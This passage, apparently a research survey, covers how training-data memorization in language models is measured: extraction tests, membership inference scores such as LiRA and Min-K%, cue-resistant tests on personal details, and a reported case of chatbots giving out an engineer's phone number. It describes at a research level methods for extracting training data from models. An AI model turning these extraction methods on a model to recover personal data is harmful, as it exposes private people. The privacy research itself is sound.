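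So far a single wrong token has counted as failure. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that could be extracted within 100,000 queries rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could compute only a lower bound on the total probability of the near matches. There are too many to add up exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has 1.6 million variants with one token replaced and more than a trillion with two.

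A tolerance of five tokens makes more sense for a novel, where a changed word hardly affects the likeness, than for a leaked record, where the five tokens could include most of a phone number. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding reproduced the wording and layout of a Wikipedia entry on a Japanese handball player but put the player in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics. The model recalled the wording, while the year looks like plausible filler. Yet the model had also learned the right year, since sampling produced the correct version with a probability of about 9%. A near-verbatim match can therefore show that the model memorized a document without showing that the detail that matters came from it.

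In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measure such partial memorization by counting misses, which are positions where the model's top choice is not the correct token even when it is given the correct preceding text. They tested Pythia 6.9B on the last ten tokens of 7,000 training sequences from seven sources. On average, 10.5% of the sequences had no misses and 18.7% had one or two. The model reproduced computer code far more readily than prose, with no misses in over 40% of the sequences from GitHub.

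The paper describes all of the other 89.5% as partially memorized, which goes too far. Every sequence came from the training data, so the experiment has no unseen text as a control. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B's top choice for the next token was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones. At 58%, a model would miss about four tokens in ten on unseen text, and four or five misses was also the most common result in Chen and Shokri's data. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that many "partially memorized" sequences may not be memorized at all.

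Sequences with one or two misses are better candidates. Chen and Shokri devised a method for recovering them that had to give a single answer for each sequence. With Pythia 6.9B, it recovered 9.1% of those with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. Greedy decoding recovers none of them by definition, so the method recovers a small part of the text that the standard test fails to detect.

### Counting the prompts that work

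All these measures start from one prompt, usually the text just before the passage. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, propose counting how many different prompts make the model produce the same text. They reason that many prompts should produce a deeply memorized text, and that each additional one increases the risk of a leak. Their test searches automatically for prompts and requires a certain number of sufficiently different ones. The number rises with the length of the text and with how well the model continues the text when given the opening words.

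By this test, Pythia 6.9B had memorized about 84% of 95 famous quotations. The researchers then had another model change at most two words in each quotation, and only three of the altered versions counted as memorized. While searching for prompts that would produce the altered versions, they found prompts that produced the original quotation in 94 of the 95 cases. They also tried 1,000 strings of random tokens and never got the model to produce any of them.

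The choice of test can reverse the trend with model size. On the same quotations, the success rate of discoverable extraction fell from 73% for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights to 46% for the one with 12 billion, while the share that passed the multi-prompt test rose from 71% to 83%. Chat formatting also affects the result. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had memorized 89.5% of the quotations as measured on the multi-prompt test, but only 20% passed in the model's usual chat format. A low rate in a chat window may therefore reflect the format more than what the model has memorized.

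The random strings are as weak a control here as they were for Schwarzschild and colleagues. An altered quotation is also a weak control, because the model is much more likely to produce the original. A better control would be a real quotation that wasn't in the model's training data, such as the basketball remark from 2026, for which a similar search found a prompt. Requiring several prompts should make such false positives rarer, but the test sometimes requires only one. It requires few prompts for a text that the model continues badly from the opening, so the test is easiest to pass where the other evidence of memorization is weakest.

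Dang and Mohaisen also report that their searches succeeded much more often for memorized quotations than for the rest. For Pythia 6.9B, the success rates were 90% and 10%. This does little to validate the test, because they had classified the quotations by whether the searches succeeded.

### Finding the real text among the candidates

Probabilistic extraction counts a success when the target appears anywhere among n outputs. The tester can recognize the target because they already know it. Someone trying to learn a secret lacks that knowledge and may end up with thousands of plausible strings, only one of which is real. Hayes and colleagues compare this to an anonymity set, a group that conceals the true item among others. The real text is hardest to pick out when its probability is no higher than that of the fabricated strings.

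Chen and Shokri's results suggest that picking out the memorized text from several samples can be difficult. As an alternative to their own method, they drew ten samples for each sequence and judged them by the model's own probabilities, but this brought no significant improvement. Hayes and colleagues' Pythia passage, which also has a single miss, counts as easy to extract because it turns up about once in six attempts. That figure overstates the leak for a person who can't tell which of the six is right.

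Hayes and colleagues reply that many sensitive strings, such as phone and card numbers, can be checked against outside sources. Someone who can check them does as well getting the right string in several attempts as in one. The danger of a low-probability leak therefore depends partly on how easy the content is to verify. A list of candidate passwords is much more useful if the account allows unlimited guesses than if it locks after three. Without a way to check, a list of a thousand possible home addresses reveals little about where someone lives, though it may still cause trouble for people at the 999 wrong addresses. Checking is rarely a problem for protected text, because the rights holder can compare the output with the original.

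The attempts that lead to a leak can come from many people. If a million people ask a chatbot nearly the same question, an answer with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Limiting each user's queries would not prevent this, and the person who received the answer could not tell how rare it was.

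## Membership inference: was this text in the training data?

Training can leave a trace of a text in a model even if the model never reproduces it. Membership inference is the attempt to detect that trace and so determine whether the text was in the training data. The tester already has the text, say a private letter, and judges whether the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens are suspiciously high.

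Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, define the test as a score with a threshold. A function s assigns a number to the text x under the model M, and the tester predicts that x is a member if

s(x; M) ≥ λ.

A lower threshold λ catches more members but also mislabels more non-members. The methods in the literature differ mainly in the choice of s.

### The main scores

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a text of T tokens,

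loss(x) = −(1/T) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(T)],

where p(t) is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the earlier example "nine every morning", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.84. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss hints at membership. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard greeting.

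One correction divides the logarithm of the text's joint probability by its size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program:

zlib score = log P(x) / zlib(x).

The result is negative, and values closer to zero suggest membership. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so it gets a poor score even if the model predicts it well. Another correction subtracts the target model's loss from the loss of a reference model that did not train on x. If the reference model's loss is much higher, the text's general predictability can't explain the difference.

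*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which scores a text by the average log probability of its K% least likely tokens. K is often 20. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. If K were 33 in the example above, only "every" would count, and the score would be log 0.2, or about −1.6.

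The most demanding method is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains many reference models, some with x in their training data and some without, and records the loss of each on x. This gives two distributions of losses. The score shows which of them better fits the target model's loss ℓ:

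LiRA score = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x).

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. LiRA corrects for the difficulty of each text, but it can require tens or hundreds of reference models.

### AUC and the rate of false accusations

Researchers usually summarize a score's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate (the share of members the test identifies) against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

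AUC averages a test's performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use to accuse a company or diagnose a leak. A test that recognizes 1% of members with certainty and ranks all other texts at random has an AUC of only 0.505. Another test might have an AUC of 0.7 and never support a confident claim about any text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They found that most earlier tests did badly by this standard.

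A weak test can leave a prior belief almost unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. An investigator has 1,000 letters and believes that 100 of them were in the training data. The test catches 8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 8 members and 45 non-members. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a letter is a member from 10% to about 15% (8 of 53), and a negative result lowers it to 9.7%.

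The general rule is

odds after a positive result = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Here the last factor is 8/5 = 1.6. Raising the investigator's belief from 10% to 95% would require a factor of 171, which a test could achieve by catching about 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Ranking GPT-2's outputs

A high rate of false positives matters less if someone checks every positive result. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the first extraction study, used membership scores this way. The researchers generated 200,000 samples with the largest version of GPT-2 and sorted them by perplexity, which is the loss on a different scale. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the full text of a common software licence, the user guidelines of a streaming site, and Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people.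 Many other samples with low perplexity were not memorized, so the team added the filters described earlier and checked the best candidates by hand and against GPT-2's training data.

Later scores have not improved this kind of ranking much. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with the openings of 1,000 training sequences and generated 20 continuations for each. When they ranked the continuations by the model's probability, the top one matched the original exactly in up to 50.7% of cases. Min-K% did marginally better, most other scores did about as well, and a few did worse.

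### How well the tests work

For years it was unclear whether membership tests did badly on language models because the tests were weak or because there was little signal to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running LiRA at a scale that others had considered too computationally demanding. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text for the largest, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

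When the models were trained for one pass over a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was highest for a model with 85 million weights and lowest for one with 489 million, so membership was not consistently easier to infer in larger models. Going from 128 to 256 reference models made almost no difference. The AUC rose above 0.7 only under less typical conditions, such as when a model trained for ten passes over the same data reached 0.797.

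Tests that need less compute can do even worse. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested six scores on a version of each Pythia model saved partway through training. They counted texts the model had already trained on as members and texts from later in training as non-members. Because the training order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them. None of the six scores did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

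Shi and colleagues tested larger models, the OLMo 2 family with 1 to 32 billion weights, and matched members and non-members as closely as they could by quality, date and vocabulary. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Among the methods that need no labeled examples, the old zlib score did best. The average AUC of these methods rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the one with 13 billion weights, but only to 0.61 for the largest. Results also depended heavily on the kind of text: the more effective methods averaged 0.88 and 0.90 on two sets of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. For ordinary prose, the results are fairly close to those of Wang and colleagues.

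Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested membership inference under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the official data in the official order, except that they swapped in some new documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair at random. The reference was the published model, which had trained on the same data without the new documents.

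One exposure to a document that the model had never seen before raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The effect is clear across the group, with the inserted document gaining more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but it is much less useful for judging a single document. The AUC was 0.767, but the test caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At this threshold, 79% of flagged documents will be members if half the documents under suspicion are members, but only 17% will be if one in twenty is a member.

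The test works much better on text the model has seen repeatedly. It detected about 6% of academic papers the model had seen once, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from about 100 pairs. A collection of documents is also much easier to test than a single one, which puts a publisher with a large archive at an advantage over someone worried about one letter. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

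The publisher still needs suitable non-members. In the same experiment, training on some academic papers raised the probability the model gave to other papers it had never seen, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership itself. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

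### Tests that use only the model's answers

Many commercial providers don't show token probabilities, so some tests use only the text a model generates. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), by Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, prompts a model with the opening of a text and samples several continuations. It then measures the share of words in the rest of the original that fall within word sequences shared with a continuation, much like the coverage measure in the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. On Wikipedia articles, the method had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. It worked less well on more recent models, such as GPT-4o.

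Other results differ widely. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of about 0.5 for every text-only method tested on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.873 for a method that turns the text into multiple-choice questions. The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

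Tests on commercial models also have a labeling problem, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Researchers usually label old texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. Janicki and colleagues did this, as did Hallinan and colleagues in several of their tests. But old and new texts differ in many ways besides membership. The popular benchmark WikiMIA pairs Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later. Wang and colleagues recount that a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best membership test on the benchmark.

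An unmatched benchmark can make a test look better or worse than it is. When Shi and colleagues replaced their matched members with random ones, the loss score's AUC on a set of mathematical web pages rose by 0.29, while the zlib score's fell by 0.31.

### The argument that membership tests cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better benchmarks won't solve the problem. In their example, an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained on the author's text must show that the test would rarely flag this text if the company had not trained on it. Measuring that rate directly means retraining the company's model many times without the text. Outsiders don't have the data, the procedure or the money to do this.

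Testing the finished model on other texts does not measure the false-positive rate for the author's text. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a model that has never seen the author's text still has a low loss on it half the time, by chance in training, but always has a high loss on other unseen texts. Testing on those texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the author's text is 50%.

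An author could instead claim only an average rate over comparable texts, as the matched comparison does, but comparable texts are hard to find. Texts written after the training cutoff differ in topic and style from earlier ones. Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but limits the test to a narrow period. The company may also have collected the relevant source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.

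Zhang and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts are a poor comparison for testing whether a published book was in the training data, even though they come from the same author and the company cannot have seen them. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and the book could just as well have been about Leo Osborne. If a company removes every excerpt of the published book from its training data, its model will still assign a higher probability to the real version than to the Osborne version. This is because publishing the book led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that mention Harry Potter, and these are still in the training data.

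Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string that the author hides in a text before publishing it. If the model ranks the real string among the top k of N equally likely strings, the false-positive rate is at most k/N, so a place in the top ten of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%. The second is a watermark, which slightly shifts the author's choice of words according to a secret random key and works on a similar principle. Both must be added before publication, so they can't help with a letter that is already online. The third is verbatim extraction of a long, unpredictable passage. Zhang and colleagues don't object to using membership scores as a filter before a proper check, as the GPT-2 study did.

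### Replies and a further complication

Some later work shows that the obstacles are smaller when a developer is open. Banaei and colleagues also tested a reference model trained on the same official data in a different random order. Using it gave an AUC of 0.745, close to the 0.767 from the exact counterpart. An outsider with the full training recipe could therefore build a close substitute for the missing comparison model, but this isn't possible when a company keeps its data secret.

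*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no preparation. Many datasets already contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses and the hashes that software uses to identify files. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones. This provides comparable non-members, but only for datasets that contain such strings. It also shows only that a model trained on the dataset, not that it trained on a particular letter.

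*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims instead to identify a set of training texts while controlling the risk of false identifications in the set. Such a guarantee can leave few or no texts identified. When Banaei and colleagues applied a similar control at 5% to their plain comparison of losses, it identified no members, even when half the candidates were members. A refined score identified about 54 of 4,832. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so an individual author can't use it to determine whether their text is one of the errors.

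Near-duplicates remain a problem even for a tester who can retrain the model at will. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Yiyong Liu, Jiayang Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 news stories that also circulated in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B many times on different combinations of the stories, and set LiRA's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using models trained on neither a story nor its variants. When only the variants were in the training data, the test flagged 99.7% of the absent stories as members. For stories without variants, the false-positive rate stayed close to 1%.

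Removing the closest duplicates did not fix this, although paraphrases caused far fewer errors. Fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than a single pass through a huge dataset, so the error rate in ordinary training is probably less extreme. Yiyong Liu and colleagues conclude that a positive result can show exposure to some version of a text without showing which one. That may be enough to explain a leak, but not to prove that a company copied a particular page.

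### A member is not necessarily the source of an output

Knowing for certain that a text was in the training data would not show that the model recalled it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a model with 140 million weights, of which 713 had been in the training data. They computed how likely the model was to continue each text correctly from its first 50 tokens. For the training text that was easiest to extract, the probability was about one in 100,000 per attempt, so a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 attempts. They found no correlation between a text's LiRA score and how easily the model reproduced it.

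That model was tiny by current standards and was trained on its data only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize. Membership and extractability may coincide more often in models that memorize large parts of books. But the result shows that a trace can be strong enough to detect and still far too weak to produce the text. For example, the 2% increase in Banaei and colleagues' experiment makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable, which hardly matters if the probability started at one in a quadrillion. Later training also weakens the trace. Documents from roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end.

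Even if a harmful answer matches a text in the training data, it may have come from a live search or a lucky guess, so the tester needs other evidence of recall.

Running a membership test on the harmful answer itself doesn't close this gap. A model mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability, so its fabrications tend to have low loss too, as the false positives among GPT-2's samples showed. A tester who set the threshold using human-written letters could easily mistake a fluent fabrication for training data.

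## Names, email addresses and phone numbers: recalled or guessed

The accepted minimum of 50 matching tokens doesn't work for most personal details. A Spanish phone number has nine digits, so it takes up at most nine tokens, and an email address is usually not much longer. But the minimum uses length only as a proxy for unpredictability, and short strings can be unpredictable too. Nine random digits have a billion possible values, so a model that correctly gives a named person's number, with no help from the prompt, has almost certainly stored it or looked it up.

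Personal details are seldom random in context. Many people build their email address from their name, and an office's phone and fax numbers may differ in a single digit. A model that has learned how contact pages usually look can work out such details from the prompt.

### Prompts that give the answer away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to find out how much apparent leakage comes from cues, meaning information in the prompt from which a model can guess the answer. They measure the cue as an overlap between the personal detail s and the prompt p:

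c(s, p) = length of the longest unbroken run of characters that s and p share / length of s.

Before comparing, they convert both to a standard format, with separate rules for emails and phone numbers. Suppose a prompt contains an office's nine-digit fax number, and the phone number that follows differs only in the last digit. The longest shared run is eight digits, so the overlap is 8/9, or about 0.89. A model that copies the first eight digits of the fax number and picks the last at random will be right one time in ten.

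The hit rate then counts only the prompts whose overlap is below a chosen threshold τ:

HR(τ) = share of details the model completes correctly, among those with c(s, p) < τ.

Luo and colleagues call this framework cue-resistant memorization. They argue that a claim of memorization is valid only if the model still succeeds when the threshold is low.

Researchers tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. They took passages from it in 32 languages, each containing one person's name, an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number and checked whether greedy decoding produced it. The reported rates imply roughly 50,000 attempts for each kind of detail.

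| Model size (weights) | Detail | Completed | Average overlap when completed | Average overlap when missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

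The largest model completed 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers, but most of the prompts already contained nearly all of the answer. When the team counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for emails fell almost to zero. The model completed phone numbers only at high thresholds such as 0.9. Many of these phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighboring extension that differed by one or two digits. Most came from French pages, which contained many near-identical numbers.

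The phone result is more convincing than the email result. The phone prompts had an average overlap of only 0.18, so at least three in five must have had an overlap below 0.5, and the models completed none of those. The average email prompt contained half the address even when the model failed, so the low-overlap group is probably smaller for emails.

### Guessing an address from a name

A second test left the original web page out of the prompt, which instead gave the person's name, sometimes with another detail, and asked for a missing detail. Across six versions of the prompt, the largest model got 172 email addresses right, about 0.06% of attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign consisted almost entirely of the person's name. For people whose names are normally written in other scripts, the model succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin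 letters. It produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian and all with digits that were already part of the person's email address.

Only three of the 172 addresses were among those the model had completed from the original pages. If the model had stored a firm link between these people and their addresses, more of the addresses would probably have appeared in both tests.

Still, a high overlap shows only that the model could have worked out the answer, not that it did. A memorized address may contain its owner's name, and the low-threshold test will then discard it. A comparison with unseen data gives stronger evidence against memorization. Luo and colleagues computed the probability that models would generate personal details from training pages and from held-out pages. In both groups, the probability rose with the overlap, along very similar curves. When the cues were strong, the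 models also correctly completed some details they had never seen. The matched comparison for longer passages uses the same reasoning.

The hit rates come from greedy decoding, so they also exclude some details that a user might see after a few samples. The study is better evidence that these models rarely output personal details without cues than that they rarely memorize them.

### Asking for any phone number at all

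Luo and colleagues also used prompts without any information about a particular person, such as a request to list some personal email addresses. For each language and kind of detail, they sampled 20,000 outputs of 256 tokens, about 328 million tokens in all. They counted 140 of the email addresses generated by the 13-billion-parameter model (0.29%) and 2,074 of the phone numbers (0.28%) as real. Some of the 140 addresses were probably generic, beginning with "info" or "service".

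Whether 2,074 matches is a lot depends on how often random digits in the right format would also have matched. A model that has learned the country codes and usual prefixes will produce some real numbers without having memorized any, and it will produce more of them in ranges where more numbers are in use. The percentage of matches alone therefore can't distinguish recall from chance.

The models had produced none of these details in the other two tests. Luo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the earlier successes came from cues. The evidence is weak, because two sets of a few hundred addresses drawn from an enormous web collection would rarely overlap even if the models had memorized all of them.

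Membership inference didn't help either. Eight tests on passages containing email addresses had average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The team reported any AUC below 0.5 as one minus that value, so random guessing would average slightly above 0.5.

### How far the results reach

All three models are small and old by current standards. The largest model completed email addresses nearly five times as often as the smallest, and phone numbers about eight times as often. Models that have memorized large parts of novels may well have memorized more contact details too. But the overlap among the successes was about the same at every size, so there is no sign that the largest model relied less on cues.

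The study also leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot or adapt it to a company's needs. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records may expose it to the same few details many times. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that they also did not try attacks that use the model's internals or are designed for personal data.

They conclude that earlier evaluations overestimated the privacy risk. One can object that if a stranger asks for a person's email address and gets the right one, that person is exposed whether the model recalled or guessed it. The usual reply is that anyone who knows the name and the naming convention could have guessed it too, so the model has added little. That seems right for a Gmail address made of a first and last name. It is less convincing when the model combines several hints that a person would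 have to search for, or when it confidently picks one address out of many plausible ones.

Whether a model recalled or guessed a private detail affects what a developer can do about it. Luo and colleagues point out that some methods for editing private details out of a model start from a list of leaked details without checking whether the model had memorized them. If the model guessed an email address from a name, there may be no record to remove, and it can guess the same way for a person who was never on the list.

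### Answers that are likely after any prompt

Low overlap between prompt and answer doesn't rule out guessing, because some answers are common enough to guess without any hint. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That sentence may be in the training data, but "John Doe" is a standard placeholder name, so the model might produce it even if it had never seen the sentence. Because the overlap is close to zero, a test that only controls for cues would count the answer as recalled.

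Tiwari and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a prompt p and a continuation s,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p).

A continuation can be probable because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because it is closely tied to this prompt, which makes the fraction large. Only the second counts as memorization in their definition. They call a training sequence prior-aware memorized if it passes two thresholds:

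P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first condition is that the model must be reasonably likely to produce the continuation, s, after its original prompt. The second is that this prompt must make s much more likely than it is in general. That general probability, P(s), is estimated by averaging the probability of s after random prompts from the training data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "John Doe" has a probability of 0.2 after the murder prompt and an average probability of 0.001 after random prompts, a ratio of 200. An obscure name might also have a probability of 0.2 after its own prompt but average only 0.00000001 after random prompts, a ratio of 20 million. If the ratio must exceed n = 1,000, only the obscure name passes.

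The method is attractive because it needs little computation. A stricter alternative, counterfactual memorization, trains models with and without a given text and compares how well they predict it, which is hardly feasible for a large commercial model. To test whether their ratio is a reasonable substitute, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 sequences that ended in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. They retrained the model without each sequence in turn and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. This is encouraging for a method that needs so little computation, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and 50 sequences in a very small model are weak grounds for judging individual cases.

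On the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under earlier definitions failed the new test. About 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed, even though each occurs only once in the training data.

The models may have stored the text despite these percentages, because the metric measures the link between a continuation and one particular prompt. A software licence that a model has stored word for word could fail if the model produces it after many different prompts. Dang and Mohaisen's test, by contrast, counts a text that many prompts can produce as deeply memorized. The two approaches give the same result for a famous quotation, which specially chosen prompts can produce but random ones almost never do, but they can give different results for boilerplate and placeholder text.

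The prior-aware metric can also mistake guessed personal details for memorized ones. An email address built from a person's full name is far more likely after a prompt containing that name than after a random prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore huge, and the metric counts the address as memorized even if the model only guessed it. Controlling for cues catches this mistake but misses "John Doe", which the prior-aware metric catches, so an investigator would want to use both.

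Rare strings are also hard to measure this way. Tiwari and colleagues prove that with c random prompts, the variance of the estimated average is at most 1/(4c). With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is therefore at most 0.005, which is precise enough for a common phrase. But the average probability of a phone number may be below one in a million, and a few unusual prompts could account for nearly all of it. If the sample misses those prompts, the estimate is too low and the phone number looks more memorized than it is.

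The method also requires the original training sequence and the model's token probabilities, and a person whose phone number a commercial chatbot gives out usually has neither. Tiwari and colleagues describe the method as a way to audit known sequences after the fact, and it isn't meant to discover unknown ones.

### The Spanish engineer's number

Gemini Flash gave out an engineer's phone number as that of an online pharmacy. Pérez Colomé, who reported the case in *El País* on November 20, 2026, calls him only Fernando. He received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from people looking for businesses or services. In August, a woman wrote to him on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order placed eight days earlier, then sent a screenshot of Gemini's answer. Others contacted him about a medical treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and where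 to take a car for cleaning.

Where he could trace the source, it was almost always Gemini Flash. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook. ChatGPT had given him the number as a restaurant's. The mistakes also exposed other people. The woman who asked about the treatment unknowingly sent a stranger her name, photograph and a private medical question.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google told *El País* the cause might be a hallucination. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, also thinks it may have appeared on business pages. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia and the University of Cambridge, suggests the models may have generated it without any such page, because the digits they produce aren't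 perfectly random.

Google's explanation is compatible with either of the others. If "hallucination" means a false statement, Gemini hallucinated when it said the number was the pharmacy's, wherever the digits came from. It could have recalled a real number from an old page and fabricated only the claim that it belonged to a new business.

Accounts of Petrini's view differ on whether the assistants retrieved the number or recalled it from training. Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, reports her saying that the assistants may be retrieving numbers that certain pages associate with businesses. According to Radar Digital, she said the number may have ended up in the data that the systems use, which sounds more like training and would therefore be recall.

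Chance alone is easy to rule out. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million. Suppose that in those three months 20 million people, about two-fifths of Spain's population, had each contacted a fabricated number with random digits. The chance that even one number would have received eight contacts is about 1 in 20,000. Something must have made this number much more likely than others.

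Hernández-Orallo's suggestion would be enough to explain the repeated number. If, after the initial 6, the model gave its most likely digit a probability of 0.4 at each of the remaining eight positions, it would generate the number made of those digits about once in 1,500 tries (0.4^8), compared with once in 100 million for random digits. A chatbot that often invents Spanish phone numbers would then give the same one to many people. It would also produce similar numbers somewhat less often, so the people who have those numbers should be getting misdirected calls too.

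The variety of businesses fits this explanation. An old company listing would normally tie the number to one line of business, so it is hard to see why the same number would come up for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a car wash. But some records would produce the same pattern, such as a directory that printed its own number beside every entry, or a web-page template whose users forgot to replace the example number.

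ChatGPT's answer, however, suggests that the number came from a real source. Two companies' models could easily have learned it from the same web page or found it in a search, but it would be quite a coincidence if both tended to make up the same nine digits. This is only one episode, so it is unclear how much weight it deserves. According to Radar Digital, a conventional web search for the number found nothing. That makes retrieval from a live page less likely, but it is only slight evidence against recall, because a page can disappear after a company has copied it into its training data.

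### What would settle it

The published facts don't decide between these explanations, but each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | With search turned off | In the training data | For invented businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a web page | The number stops appearing | It may or may not be there | It should rarely appear |
| Recall of an old page | It can still appear | It is there, near business text | It may appear if the name resembles one on the page |
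| Non-random digits | It can still appear | It need not be there | It appears often, along with other favored numbers |

The quickest evidence would be the record of the original conversations. If Google or OpenAI logs the searches an assistant runs and the pages it opens, those logs would show whether the digits came from a page. A screenshot with a cited source might also be enough, though a citation shows only what the assistant linked to.

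Without such a log, a tester could repeat the questions with search turned off. If the model still gave the number, the search tool could not be supplying it. A few failures would show little, because even after 300 in a row, the model could still be giving the number nearly 1% of the time. The provider may also have changed the model or blocked the number since the story appeared, so a failure in December is weak evidence about what the model could do in August.

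The companies could test whether the number was recalled or invented with non-random digits by searching their training data for it, with and without the country code and with different spacing. Finding it beside dozens of businesses would strongly support recall. If neither company found it, recall would be very unlikely. Outsiders could search public web archives from before 2021, and the phone company could say who had the line earlier. If a business once had it, that would support Fernando's suspicion but not prove it, since many numbers have had a previous owner and very few turn up in chatbot answers.

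A company could also compute how likely its model is to produce Fernando's number after questions about real and invented businesses, and compare that with the results for a thousand other well-formed numbers. If only his number stood out, a stored record would be the better explanation, but if dozens with similar digit patterns did, Hernández-Orallo's explanation would be better. The prior-aware metric alone couldn't separate the two explanations, because it would mark the number as generic whether the model simply favors those digits or memorized them from a widely copied template.

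### Other misdirected numbers in 2026

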